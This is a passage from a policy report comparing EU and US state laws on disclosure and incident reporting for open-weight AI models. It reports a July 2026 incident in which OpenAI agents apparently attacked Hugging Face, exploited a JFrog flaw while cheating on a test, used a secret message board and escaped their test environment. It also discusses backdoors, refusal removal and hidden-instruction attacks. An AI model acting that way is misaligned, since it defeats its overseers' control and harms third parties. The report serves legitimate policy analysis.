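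The estimate can't settle Large 4's status, but Mistral could by publishing its own calculation, which would give attackers nothing useful. The Commission could also settle the question through the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires it to publish.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act sets general duties, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to meet them. The Code's *Safety and Security* chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* gives OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all closed models, as examples of what the chapter covers. *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits developers to using methods that are at least state of the art in most cases, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk.

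A developer that signs the chapter writes a safety framework explaining how it will judge and manage risks, and sends it to the AI Office. It also prepares a report on each covered model, with the model's test results and safeguards and the developer's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. The report must describe conditions that would undermine those reasons. Z.ai's framework for open models has no equivalent.

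The AI Office normally receives the model report by the time the model goes on the market, though the developer does not need its approval to release the model. A developer acting in good faith can submit an interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later. For an open model, the AI Office could therefore receive the full report after thousands of people have downloaded the weights.

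The public gets only summaries of the framework and model reports, which signatories publish, for example on their websites, "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories can leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The necessity condition gives developers considerable room to decide that publication is unnecessary. It should be easier to meet for open-weight models, because everyone who runs a copy could help reduce the risk.

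The chapter also sets deadlines for the first report of a serious incident to the AI Office:

| Type of incident | Deadline after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

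Developers then provide updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports go to authorities, not the public. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has separate reporting rules for flaws in ordinary software.

The Commission treats a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so these duties can cover incidents before release. OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face to its own agents on 20 July. If the five-day limit applied, its first report was due by 25 July. These rules would cover an incident like the one the ROME team described only if the model presented systemic risk.

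### Duties that assume control

Several of these duties depend on control that an open developer gives up when it releases the weights. It cannot monitor private copies, filter the requests they receive or fully carry out a recall order. The chapter's duty to protect the weights against theft ends when the developer publishes or deletes them. The deadlines for incident reports start only when the developer learns that its model was involved, and if a criminal runs a downloaded copy, the developer may never find out.

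The chapter partly accounts for these limits. It lists delaying the release of weights as a possible safety measure, and lets developers give outside evaluators access by publishing the weights. It also says evaluators should match the techniques that realistic attackers would use to bring out a model's abilities. For open weights, those techniques include fine-tuning, so a serious evaluation should look much like OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss.

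The Act's duties do not apply to most people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, they become providers of the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals or adding a backdoor usually takes far less. The Commission explains that a developer cannot reasonably foresee how very large modifications will change the risk. By the same reasoning, the developer should foresee common modifications that take little computation and include them in its own risk assessment.

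### Who has signed, and what Mistral has published

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Of these, Mistral is the most prominent company whose business centres on open weights, but Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have also published open models. xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the safety chapter. The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, also included IBM, Aleph Alpha and Pleias, which have released open models, but no major Chinese developer. Meta has refused to sign. The law applies to all these companies whether or not they signed, and the Commission expects those outside the Code to explain how else they comply and to answer more requests for information.

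Signing the safety chapter makes no practical difference to a company until it has a model with systemic risk. The page *Mistral Large 3.0* on Mistral AI's legal site classifies the model simply as a "General Purpose AI Model" and offers documentation to download, which is more than many open developers provide. But if the classification is right, Mistral did not have to send the AI Office a safety report on Large 3.

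Mistral's public training summary for Ministral 3 3B shows the limits of that kind of disclosure. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), an assessment by a research group in Dublin, gave the summary's general information 62 out of 100 for clarity and 70 for completeness. Mistral had last updated the summary on 31 July 2026, two days before the Commission could fine the company. The summary mentions user data as a source, but Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave Mistral zero on a question about which of its products supplied the most user data for training.

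Mistral promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a frontier safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed 12 companies that had published one by December 2025, and Mistral was not among them. It may have published one since.

Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks. The company also acknowledged that the model could make real attacks easier, and tested it with security companies and state authorities before releasing the weights. These disclosures are useful, but OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss showed that a refusal rate can reveal little about how a retrained copy will behave.

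### The dispute over cost, coverage and labels

In 2023, before the Act took effect, GitHub, Hugging Face, EleutherAI and other open-source groups asked EU legislators to make its duties proportionate and to clarify that they would not apply to people who collaborate on open-source components. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, complaining that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

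If a group of organisations develops a model together, the Commission says the provider is usually the coordinator but might be the group itself, depending on the case. Volunteers on collaborative projects might not know who is responsible until someone asks for a document. The Commission's guidelines could also change, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The cost argument is weaker for security disclosure than for the Act as a whole. A small open-source developer below the systemic-risk threshold has to write a copyright policy and a training summary, but does not have to run safety tests. After consultation, the Commission also raised the general-purpose threshold to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, having found that its example models below that level came from noncommercial research groups. Some very small models still exceed the threshold, including one in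 the guidelines with 600 million parameters.

A company that uses 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train a model can afford to test it properly. Mistral, for example, raised €3 billion in September 2026, and testing Large 4 properly would cost a small fraction of that. Companies of this size can argue more convincingly for clear rules than for an exemption.

The threshold can also miss dangerous models. By the rough formula, GLM-5.3-Flash would have to be trained on 93 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, yet Anthropic's researchers got the model to build a working exploit. The rules for counting computation make such misses more likely, because a developer that trains a small model to imitate a large one does not have to count the computation used to train the large one. The small model can gain much of the large one's ability and remain below the threshold.

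The Act lets the Commission designate such models as posing systemic risk, but someone must first notice the danger, perhaps after the weights are public. Lowering the threshold would catch more of them but would also burden many harmless projects. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that regulators should focus on the few companies developing the most capable models. That is reasonable if "most capable" refers to test results as well as computation. The Act could also require any commercial open developer that has tested for dangerous capabilities to publish a summary, which would add little work because the tests already exist. Developers might then avoid testing, so the Act would need to require a basic test for models that are good at programming.

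Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing", or describing a restricted release as open source, because it released Large 3's weights but kept its training data private. That criticism is fair under a strict definition of open-source AI. The Act's definition is looser, and a model can qualify without its training data if the licence is free and the other required information is public.

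Large 4 raises a different problem, because its licence restricts who can host it. Mistral accurately calls the model "open weight". If a developer described a similar release as open source, customers might wrongly assume they could host it freely. They might also not ask for documentation, assuming the Act exempted the developer from providing it.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order changes or a recall, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance. This extension covers DeepSeek's original R1 but not OpenAI's gpt-oss, which was released three days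 after the duties began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. According to Mondaq, some requests concerned safety, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published training summaries or taken part in informal talks with the regulator. Open-source developers must also publish these summaries, but the Commission has not named the companies, so outsiders can't tell how many of them publish weights.

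Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, describes the regulator's approach before August as very cooperative. The questions have since become more pointed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies had changed. By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any model provider.

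The regulator still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' claims, including claims about computation. Verification matters because a provider that underestimated its computation might never notify the Commission. In the case of Large 4, outsiders had to estimate from press reports whether the strictest duties applied.

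Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes two channels for reporting problems to the AI Office. One is an anonymous channel for people with inside knowledge, and the other is for companies that build on someone else's model. A medical software company could use the second channel to complain that an open developer had failed to provide required documentation. An ordinary user can't make this complaint through the general complaints tool, because it excludes the duties in Articles 53 to 55.

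### Developers outside the EU

A developer in Beijing or California becomes a provider under the Act if it makes its model available in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. Uploading the weights to a public site such as Hugging Face is enough, and the developer is responsible rather than the site. Moonshot and Z.ai can therefore fall under the Act even though they have no European office.

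The Act may be harder to enforce against foreign developers. A foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative in the EU, which gives the AI Office someone to contact. The exemption removes that requirement for other open-source models. If a foreign developer ignored a fine or recall order, the Commission might be able to do little to enforce it unless the developer had customers or assets in the EU.

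A developer can also clearly and explicitly exclude the EU from its licence. If a European company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The company would have to summarise training data it has never seen and, for a model with systemic risk, assess dangers that perhaps only the original developer has tested for.

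## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting exploited vulnerabilities

The AI Act covers models, but the programs that load and run them can fall under another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act. It sets security rules for "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connect to a device or network. Most of its provisions apply from 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in one of their products. A manufacturer is whoever supplies the product commercially under its own name, so the term includes software companies. It is much less clear whether the duty covers a file of model weights.

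### What triggers a report

Manufacturers must report two kinds of event. The first is an actively exploited vulnerability, meaning one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a previously unknown flaw does not trigger a report without evidence of exploitation. Wiz's discovery of the Ollama flaw in 2024 would not by itself have required a report. China's 2021 rule also covers flaws that nobody has exploited.

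The definition may not cover vulnerabilities exploited by AI agents, such as the flaw in JFrog's software that OpenAI's agents exploited. OpenAI had not permitted this, but it is uncertain whether an agent cheating on a test counts as a "malicious actor". If it does not, a company in JFrog's position would have no duty to report the exploitation.

The other kind of event is a severe incident, one that harms or could harm a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that could put malicious code into the product or its users' systems. For example, an attacker who took over a company's channel for security updates would cause a severe incident, even if the product's own code had no flaw.

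Manufacturers then have to meet a series of deadlines:

| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within a month of the fuller notification |
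| Notice to users | After becoming aware, with no deadline in hours | After becoming aware, with no deadline in hours |

A manufacturer becomes "aware" once it is reasonably certain that the event has happened. It may assess the evidence first, but must do so as soon as possible. The early warning names the EU countries where the manufacturer knows the product is available. The 72-hour notification adds an initial assessment, any measures the manufacturer has taken and any steps users can take.

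The final deadline for an exploited vulnerability fits ordinary software better than AI models. A backdoor introduced during a model's original training may never get a fix. The 14-day period for the final report would then never begin, unless advice to stop using the model counts as a mitigation.

The reporting duty also covers products sold before it began. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* says the duty continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product. This is useful for downloaded software, which people may run for years after its last update. But a manufacturer does not have to report exploitation it knew about before 11 September 2026.

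### Who learns about the flaw

Manufacturers file their reports through an online platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the manufacturer selects a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the EU country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. ENISA normally receives the report at the same time as the CSIRT. The CSIRT forwards it to its counterparts in other EU countries where the product is available, and gives some of the information to the authorities that enforce product rules.

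In exceptional cases, the CSIRT can delay sharing a report, and ENISA sees only part of it at first. These limits are reasonable because the platform may hold details of unfixed flaws that attackers are using.

A company with no EU office reports to the CSIRT in the country where its authorised representative is based. If it has no representative, it uses its importer's country, or its distributor's if it has no importer. If it has none of these, it uses the country with the most users. A developer that lets anyone download its software without registering may not know which country that is.

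These reports are not public. Manufacturers must separately tell affected users and, where appropriate, all users, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*. A manufacturer that does not know who downloaded its software would probably have to publish a notice. CSIRTs can also inform the public if necessary, and ENISA adds publicly known flaws to a European database if the manufacturer agrees.

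It is too early to judge how well the system works. In early November 2026, ENISA's introductory page for the platform, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, did not include a count of reports. ENISA must prepare a report on trends every two years, and the first is not due until September 2028.

### Three positions an open-source project can be in

Some open-source projects are outside the Act. An individual who gives software away without making money from it has no duties under it, and neither do people who contribute code to a project but do not control its releases. The law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) summarises guidance that the European Commission approved on 27 July. Under that guidance, a donation link on a website does not make a project commercial, but effectively requiring people to donate for access can.

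An organisation can instead be an "open-source software steward", which provides sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping that software viable. Under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), stewards include certain foundations and some companies that publish open-source software. Stewards need a security policy that encourages secure development, good handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting. Unlike manufacturers, they do not face administrative fines, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

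The third position is manufacturer, which has the full set of duties. A company becomes a manufacturer if it charges for the software or uses free software to make money from other products or services. It can also become one by requiring users' personal data for purposes other than improving security, compatibility or interoperability. Selling optional support separately does not make a company a manufacturer. Orrick says a company that offers both free and paid versions of a program has a steward's duties for the free version.

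Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* criticises the Commission for not exempting organisations that provide only incidental support. A company that occasionally helps with someone else's project therefore cannot be sure whether it counts as a steward.

Some people may not know that they need to ask whether the Act applies to them. This does no harm to a hobbyist outside its scope, but a small company that has never heard of the Act could easily miss the 24-hour deadline for reporting an exploited vulnerability.

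### When stewards must start reporting

Stewards will also have to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, to the extent that they are involved in developing the product. Sources disagree about when this duty begins. ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (July 2026) lists stewards alongside manufacturers and gives no later date for stewards. The Eclipse Foundation's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform feedback collection space*, a late-August mailing-list message to open-source organisations, gives 11 September as the start date for both groups.

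The better reading is that stewards don't have to report until 11 December 2027. Article 14 requires manufacturers to report, and Article 24(3) extends that duty to stewards. Under Article 71(2), the Act generally applies from December 2027, but Article 14 and the chapter on bodies that assess products apply earlier. Article 24 has no earlier date, so the stewards' duty starts with the rest of the Act. ENISA explained this in an October update to its answers, which refer to the Commission's July guidance for more detail on reporting. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point authoritatively, but a foundation can reasonably plan for 2027.

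### A free inference server inside paid products

An inference server is a program that loads a model and answers requests from other programs. Suppose a foundation maintains an open-source one, and dozens of companies build it into products they sell. The foundation would probably be a steward. If attackers began exploiting a flaw in the server this year, the foundation would not have to report it.

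NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the maker of the final product must report an exploited flaw in a third-party component once it confirms that its product is affected. The authorities could therefore receive dozens of reports about one flaw without hearing from the component's developers, who know the code best. Those developers might also have to answer urgent questions from every company facing a deadline, on top of the bug reports that already overwhelm many volunteers.

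Once the rest of the Act applies, manufacturers that find a flaw in a component should tell its maintainer and, where applicable, share their fix. A usable fix would help volunteer maintainers more than another bug report.

Hugging Face's Transformers library is harder to classify because a company, not a foundation, publishes it. The library is free, which suggests that Hugging Face is its steward. But Hugging Face also sells services, and it could be the library's manufacturer if it used the library to make money from them. As a manufacturer, it would already have to report a flaw like the one Pluto found if attackers exploited it.

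### A company that builds on a downloaded model

If a company builds a downloaded open-weight model into a contract-review program and sells it to law firms to install on their own computers, the company is a manufacturer under the Act. Its duties cover the whole product, including any components it did not make.

The Act defines "vulnerability" broadly. Springlex's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* quotes the definition as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. If someone hid instructions in a contract and the program sent that person a client's files, the company would probably have to report it, even though the weakness was in how the model handled the instructions. The company would probably also have to report an attacker's use of a backdoor in the weights.

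The Act usually does not apply if a company runs the model on its own servers and customers reach it only through a web browser. The Act does cover an app that customers install, along with any online service the company developed that the app needs to work. A developer of closed models that offers a phone app therefore has to report some flaws in the service the app relies on, while a company that publishes only free weights may have nothing to report.

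People who modify models could also come under the Cyber Resilience Act more easily than under the AI Act. Under the AI Act, they normally become responsible for a new version only if they use more than a third of the original training computation. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the test is how the change affects security. cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA* summarises this test as "about risk, not size". Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a company that fine-tuned away the contract program's protection against hidden instructions and then resold the program could have a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, however little computation it used.

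### Whether weights count as software

The Act defines software as the part of an electronic information system that consists of "computer code". In the March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), computer code generally means either machine code or source code. Machine code is the instructions a processor carries out directly, while source code is the instructions people write in a programming language. The approved guidance also covers both, according to cyberresilienceact.eu.

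Weights fit neither description. They are numbers that a separate program uses in its calculations, so a file containing only weights, such as one in the Safetensors format, probably isn't software on this reading. The counterargument is that the weights determine what the program produces, much as ordinary instructions would. A court might also take into account the word "generally" in the draft. The Commission has said it may publish further guidance on how the Act interacts with the AI Act, which would be a good place to say whether weights count as software.

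Many model releases also contain code, for example in chat templates or Pickle files. That code is much easier to classify as software than the weights are, so an exploited flaw in a template could be reportable even if a flaw in the weights was not.

Even if weights counted as software, it would be unclear whether an open-weight model was open source. To be open source under the Act, software must have public source code and a licence that allows free use, modification and sharing. A developer could argue that the weights are the source code because people modify them directly, but others could argue that it is the training code and data, which many open-weight developers keep private.

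Whether weights count as software would matter most for companies that publish weights and sell related services. If the weights of Mistral's Large 4 were software, Mistral would probably be their manufacturer, because it requires a commercial licence for some uses and so does not grant all the rights the Act requires of open-source software. Moonshot gives away Kimi K3's weights but sells access to the same model, so it might be either a steward or a manufacturer.

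Treating weights as software would make more developers report exploited backdoors, but it would also create duties that are hard to carry out. Manufacturers must normally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, which a developer may be unable to do for a backdoor in the weights. I think a rule for weights should therefore focus on warning the public, which a developer can do even without a fix.

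### Exploited flaws, not dangerous capabilities

Even if all these questions were settled in favour of broad coverage, the Act's reporting duty would leave out much of what open developers know about security. For example, they would not have to report an unexploited backdoor. The Act allows anyone to report such flaws and near misses voluntarily, but ENISA's platform does not yet accept voluntary reports, so these have to be sent directly to a national CSIRT.

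The reporting duty also does not cover dangerous capabilities, because the ability to write an exploit is not itself a defect in the model. GLM-5.3 built working attacks on Firefox in tests. If criminals used it to attack a commercial browser, the browser's manufacturer would have to report the exploited vulnerability, but Z.ai would not have to report that its model could produce the attack. The AI Act could require Z.ai to test for that ability and report serious incidents, but only if the model presents systemic risk.

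## California, New York and Illinois: publication duties for frontier developers

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) comes closer than the Cyber Resilience Act to making developers disclose dangerous capabilities. It requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and what they found for each new model. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which apply from 1 January 2027.

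### Which developers SB 53 covers

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun training, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The total includes the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

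SB 53 has no exemption for open-source AI. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which covers publishing the model's weights. A developer whose model is large enough therefore has the same duties whether or not it publishes the weights.

SB 53 mostly does not cover people who modify someone else's model. On the most natural reading, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it uses the threshold amount of computing power itself. A company that downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals would therefore have no duties under the law, however dangerous the result.

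### What covered developers must disclose

| Duty | Which frontier developers | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and review it every year | Large | The public |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new frontier model | All | The public |
| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | Large | The public |
| Summarise risks from the company's internal use of its models, normally every three months | Large | California's Office of Emergency Services |
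| Report critical safety incidents | All | California's Office of Emergency Services |

The developer must explain in its framework how it sets risk thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must follow the framework and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

The state does not set the thresholds or choose the tests, so an open developer has to run a worst-case fine-tuning test only if it has promised one in its framework. If it makes that promise and skips the test, the state can seek a penalty. Developers with vaguer frameworks face less risk of a penalty, which gives companies a reason to promise little.

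The basic transparency report covers facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in an ordinary model card. These requirements are an improvement for open models. Meta, for example, had released its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own framework, and SB 53 would require at least a summary for any model above the threshold.

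Developers can redact information when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. OpenAI published gpt-oss's scores but withheld some of its training data, which these rules would probably allow. They might not allow OpenAI to withhold its thresholds, because the framework has to describe how the developer defines and assesses them.

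### Which dangers count

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

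The condition about human oversight leaves a gap for attacks that a person directs. An attack can count if a criminal sets an agent loose on a hospital network, but probably not if the criminal uses the same model to write an exploit and then directs each step. Much of the concern about GLM-5.3 involved this second kind of use. A developer could arguably leave exploit-writing scores out of its summary, even though the model's ability is the same in both cases.

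SB 53 handles marginal risk better. Developers can disregard information that a model provides if the public can already get it in a similar form, but only from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can't dismiss dangerous biology advice on the grounds that a competitor's open model gives the same advice. This avoids the rising baseline that weakened OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss, but the exclusion covers only information and doesn't settle how to compare what models can do as agents.

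### A gap in staged releases

Giving a model to others mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so a developer can let security partners test it before publishing anything. Selling access does count, so if SB 53 had covered Kimi K3, Moonshot would have owed a transparency report when it launched the model on 16 July, rather than 11 days later, when it released the technical report.

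SB 53 requires a report only for a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. If a company sells access to a model in March and publishes the same weights in June, the model is arguably neither new nor modified. The company might not have to publish another report, even though anyone could now retrain the model and the company could no longer recall it. A developer can close this gap by treating the release of weights as a separate decision in its framework, but it would be better if the law required a new assessment before the release.

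### Incidents after the weights are public

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. SB 53 lists four kinds of incident, and publishing the weights changes what the developer can know about each:

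| Critical safety incident | During development or on the developer's own service | In a copy someone else runs |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of the weights, causing death or injury | Security logs may reveal it | Access is no longer unauthorised, and most open licences allow modification |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | The developer can search its records of requests | The harm would be widely known, but the developer has no record linking it to the model |
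| Loss of control of the model, causing death or injury | The developer may be able to see what the model did | The developer depends on the operator, police or press |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, showing materially greater catastrophic risk | The developer's own logs are the best evidence | The developer has no controls over the copy for the model to get around |

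The first and last categories therefore mostly stop applying once the weights are public. A private copy could deceive the hospital running it, but the law covers only deception of the developer. The middle two still apply, but the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that never learns of an incident can't miss the deadline.

The framework must explain how the developer identifies incidents. An open-source developer could promise to take reports from hosting platforms and from people who run the model, which would give it some chance of learning about incidents.

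The category about deception most closely matches the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which agents used a secret message board and broke out of their test environment. SB 53 excludes behaviour in tests designed to bring out deception, but ExploitGym was designed to test hacking. If the incident qualified and OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, its report was due by 4 August. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed one, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

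Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services. This is useful for open models, because the person running a copy may be the only witness. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. From 1 January 2027 it must also produce an annual report on incidents. The information will be anonymised and aggregated, so it will be of little use to people who hold copies; a hospital, for example, could not tell whether its own model was involved.

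#### Employees who know more

SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. If they reasonably believe there is a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, a frontier developer cannot punish them for reporting it to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues, or use a contract to prevent them from doing so. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

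These protections cover more models than the publication duties, because they apply to any foundation model from a frontier developer, not only those above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An employee could therefore report a danger in a small open-weight model that does not require a transparency report. The new protections do not cover employees who tell the press or the people who have downloaded the model.

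### Which open developers are covered

Companies do not have to publish how much computation they use in training, so outsiders can only infer who is covered. OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published open weights, have revenue far above $500 million and very probably have a model above the threshold. All three have also published safety frameworks.

Their open models may still be exempt from the main duty, because a transparency report is due only when the model itself exceeds the threshold. By the rough formula used for the EU threshold, gpt-oss-120b would have needed about 139 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, even counting all of its roughly 120 billion parameters. That is almost four times what the small models in the European Commission's examples used. OpenAI released gpt-oss before SB 53 took effect, and it would probably not have to publish tests like those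 for a similar model today. The law may therefore produce more information about these companies' closed flagship models than about their open ones.

Most of the leading open-weight developers appear to be below the threshold. Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it, Mistral Large 4 more than 320 trillion and GLM-5.3 about 420 trillion. If Moonshot trained K3 on 36 trillion tokens, it used less than a quarter of the computation set by SB 53's threshold. These are estimates, and any of the companies could be training a larger model.

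A Chinese developer that crossed the threshold would legally have the same duties, but California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no assets in the United States. The statute states that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider the views of the open-source community. Lowering the threshold to the EU's level might cover K3 but probably not GLM-5.3-Flash, so a test of model capabilities would work better than a lower threshold.

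### What New York and Illinois change

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out further from California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that an amendment signed on 27 March brought the two closer together. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July. Both states use California's computing and revenue thresholds, but add to its rules:

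| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty for most violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

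The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) starts the 72 hours when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses the same "reasonable belief" test. This test could matter more to open developers than the shorter deadline, because a developer that receives convincing evidence from a researcher that a downloaded copy caused a serious incident can't safely ignore it and claim that it never discovered the incident.

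Large developers must also file a statement giving their owners, offices and contacts, and each state will publish a list of those that have filed. Outsiders will then be able to see which companies consider themselves covered. In the EU, they still have to guess this for a model like Mistral Large 4. The statement does not have to include training computation, so the list won't show whether a missing company is below the threshold or breaking the law. A company that fails to file can be penalized $1,000 a day.

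New York's act applies to models developed, deployed or "operating in whole or in part" in the state. An open model can operate there because someone in the state downloaded it. A foreign developer may therefore come under the act without doing business in New York, though that would not make a fine easier to collect.

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a large developer has followed its framework and published what it should. The auditor can see unredacted documents but cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the auditor's pay cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

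When METR reviewed gpt-oss, OpenAI had the right to approve what METR published. In Illinois, a developer can redact the audit report only for reasons the law lists, which should make it harder to remove mere criticism. But the auditor checks procedures and does not have to test the model. The auditor could find that a developer skipped a promised fine-tuning test, but perhaps only months after the weights became public. An open-source developer's customers would benefit more from an audit finished before release.

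### Enforcement so far

The California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving OpenAI's models. The office had already opened a formal investigation of the attack on Hugging Face and said it was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

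Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in mid-November 2026. The California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) also reports allegations of deceptive safety claims. SB 53 addresses similar conduct by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a public nuisance claim does not depend on that law. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

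The suit concerns a closed developer and incidents in its own tests. It may still matter to open developers, because if a court accepts the nuisance claim, states would have a way to act against companies that SB 53 does not cover. California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

The maximum penalty of $1 million is modest, at 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must publish basic reports and report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties do not apply to them. Illinois's audits should provide regular public evidence of whether large developers comply, but the first ones are more than a year away.

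### Federal attempts to override state law

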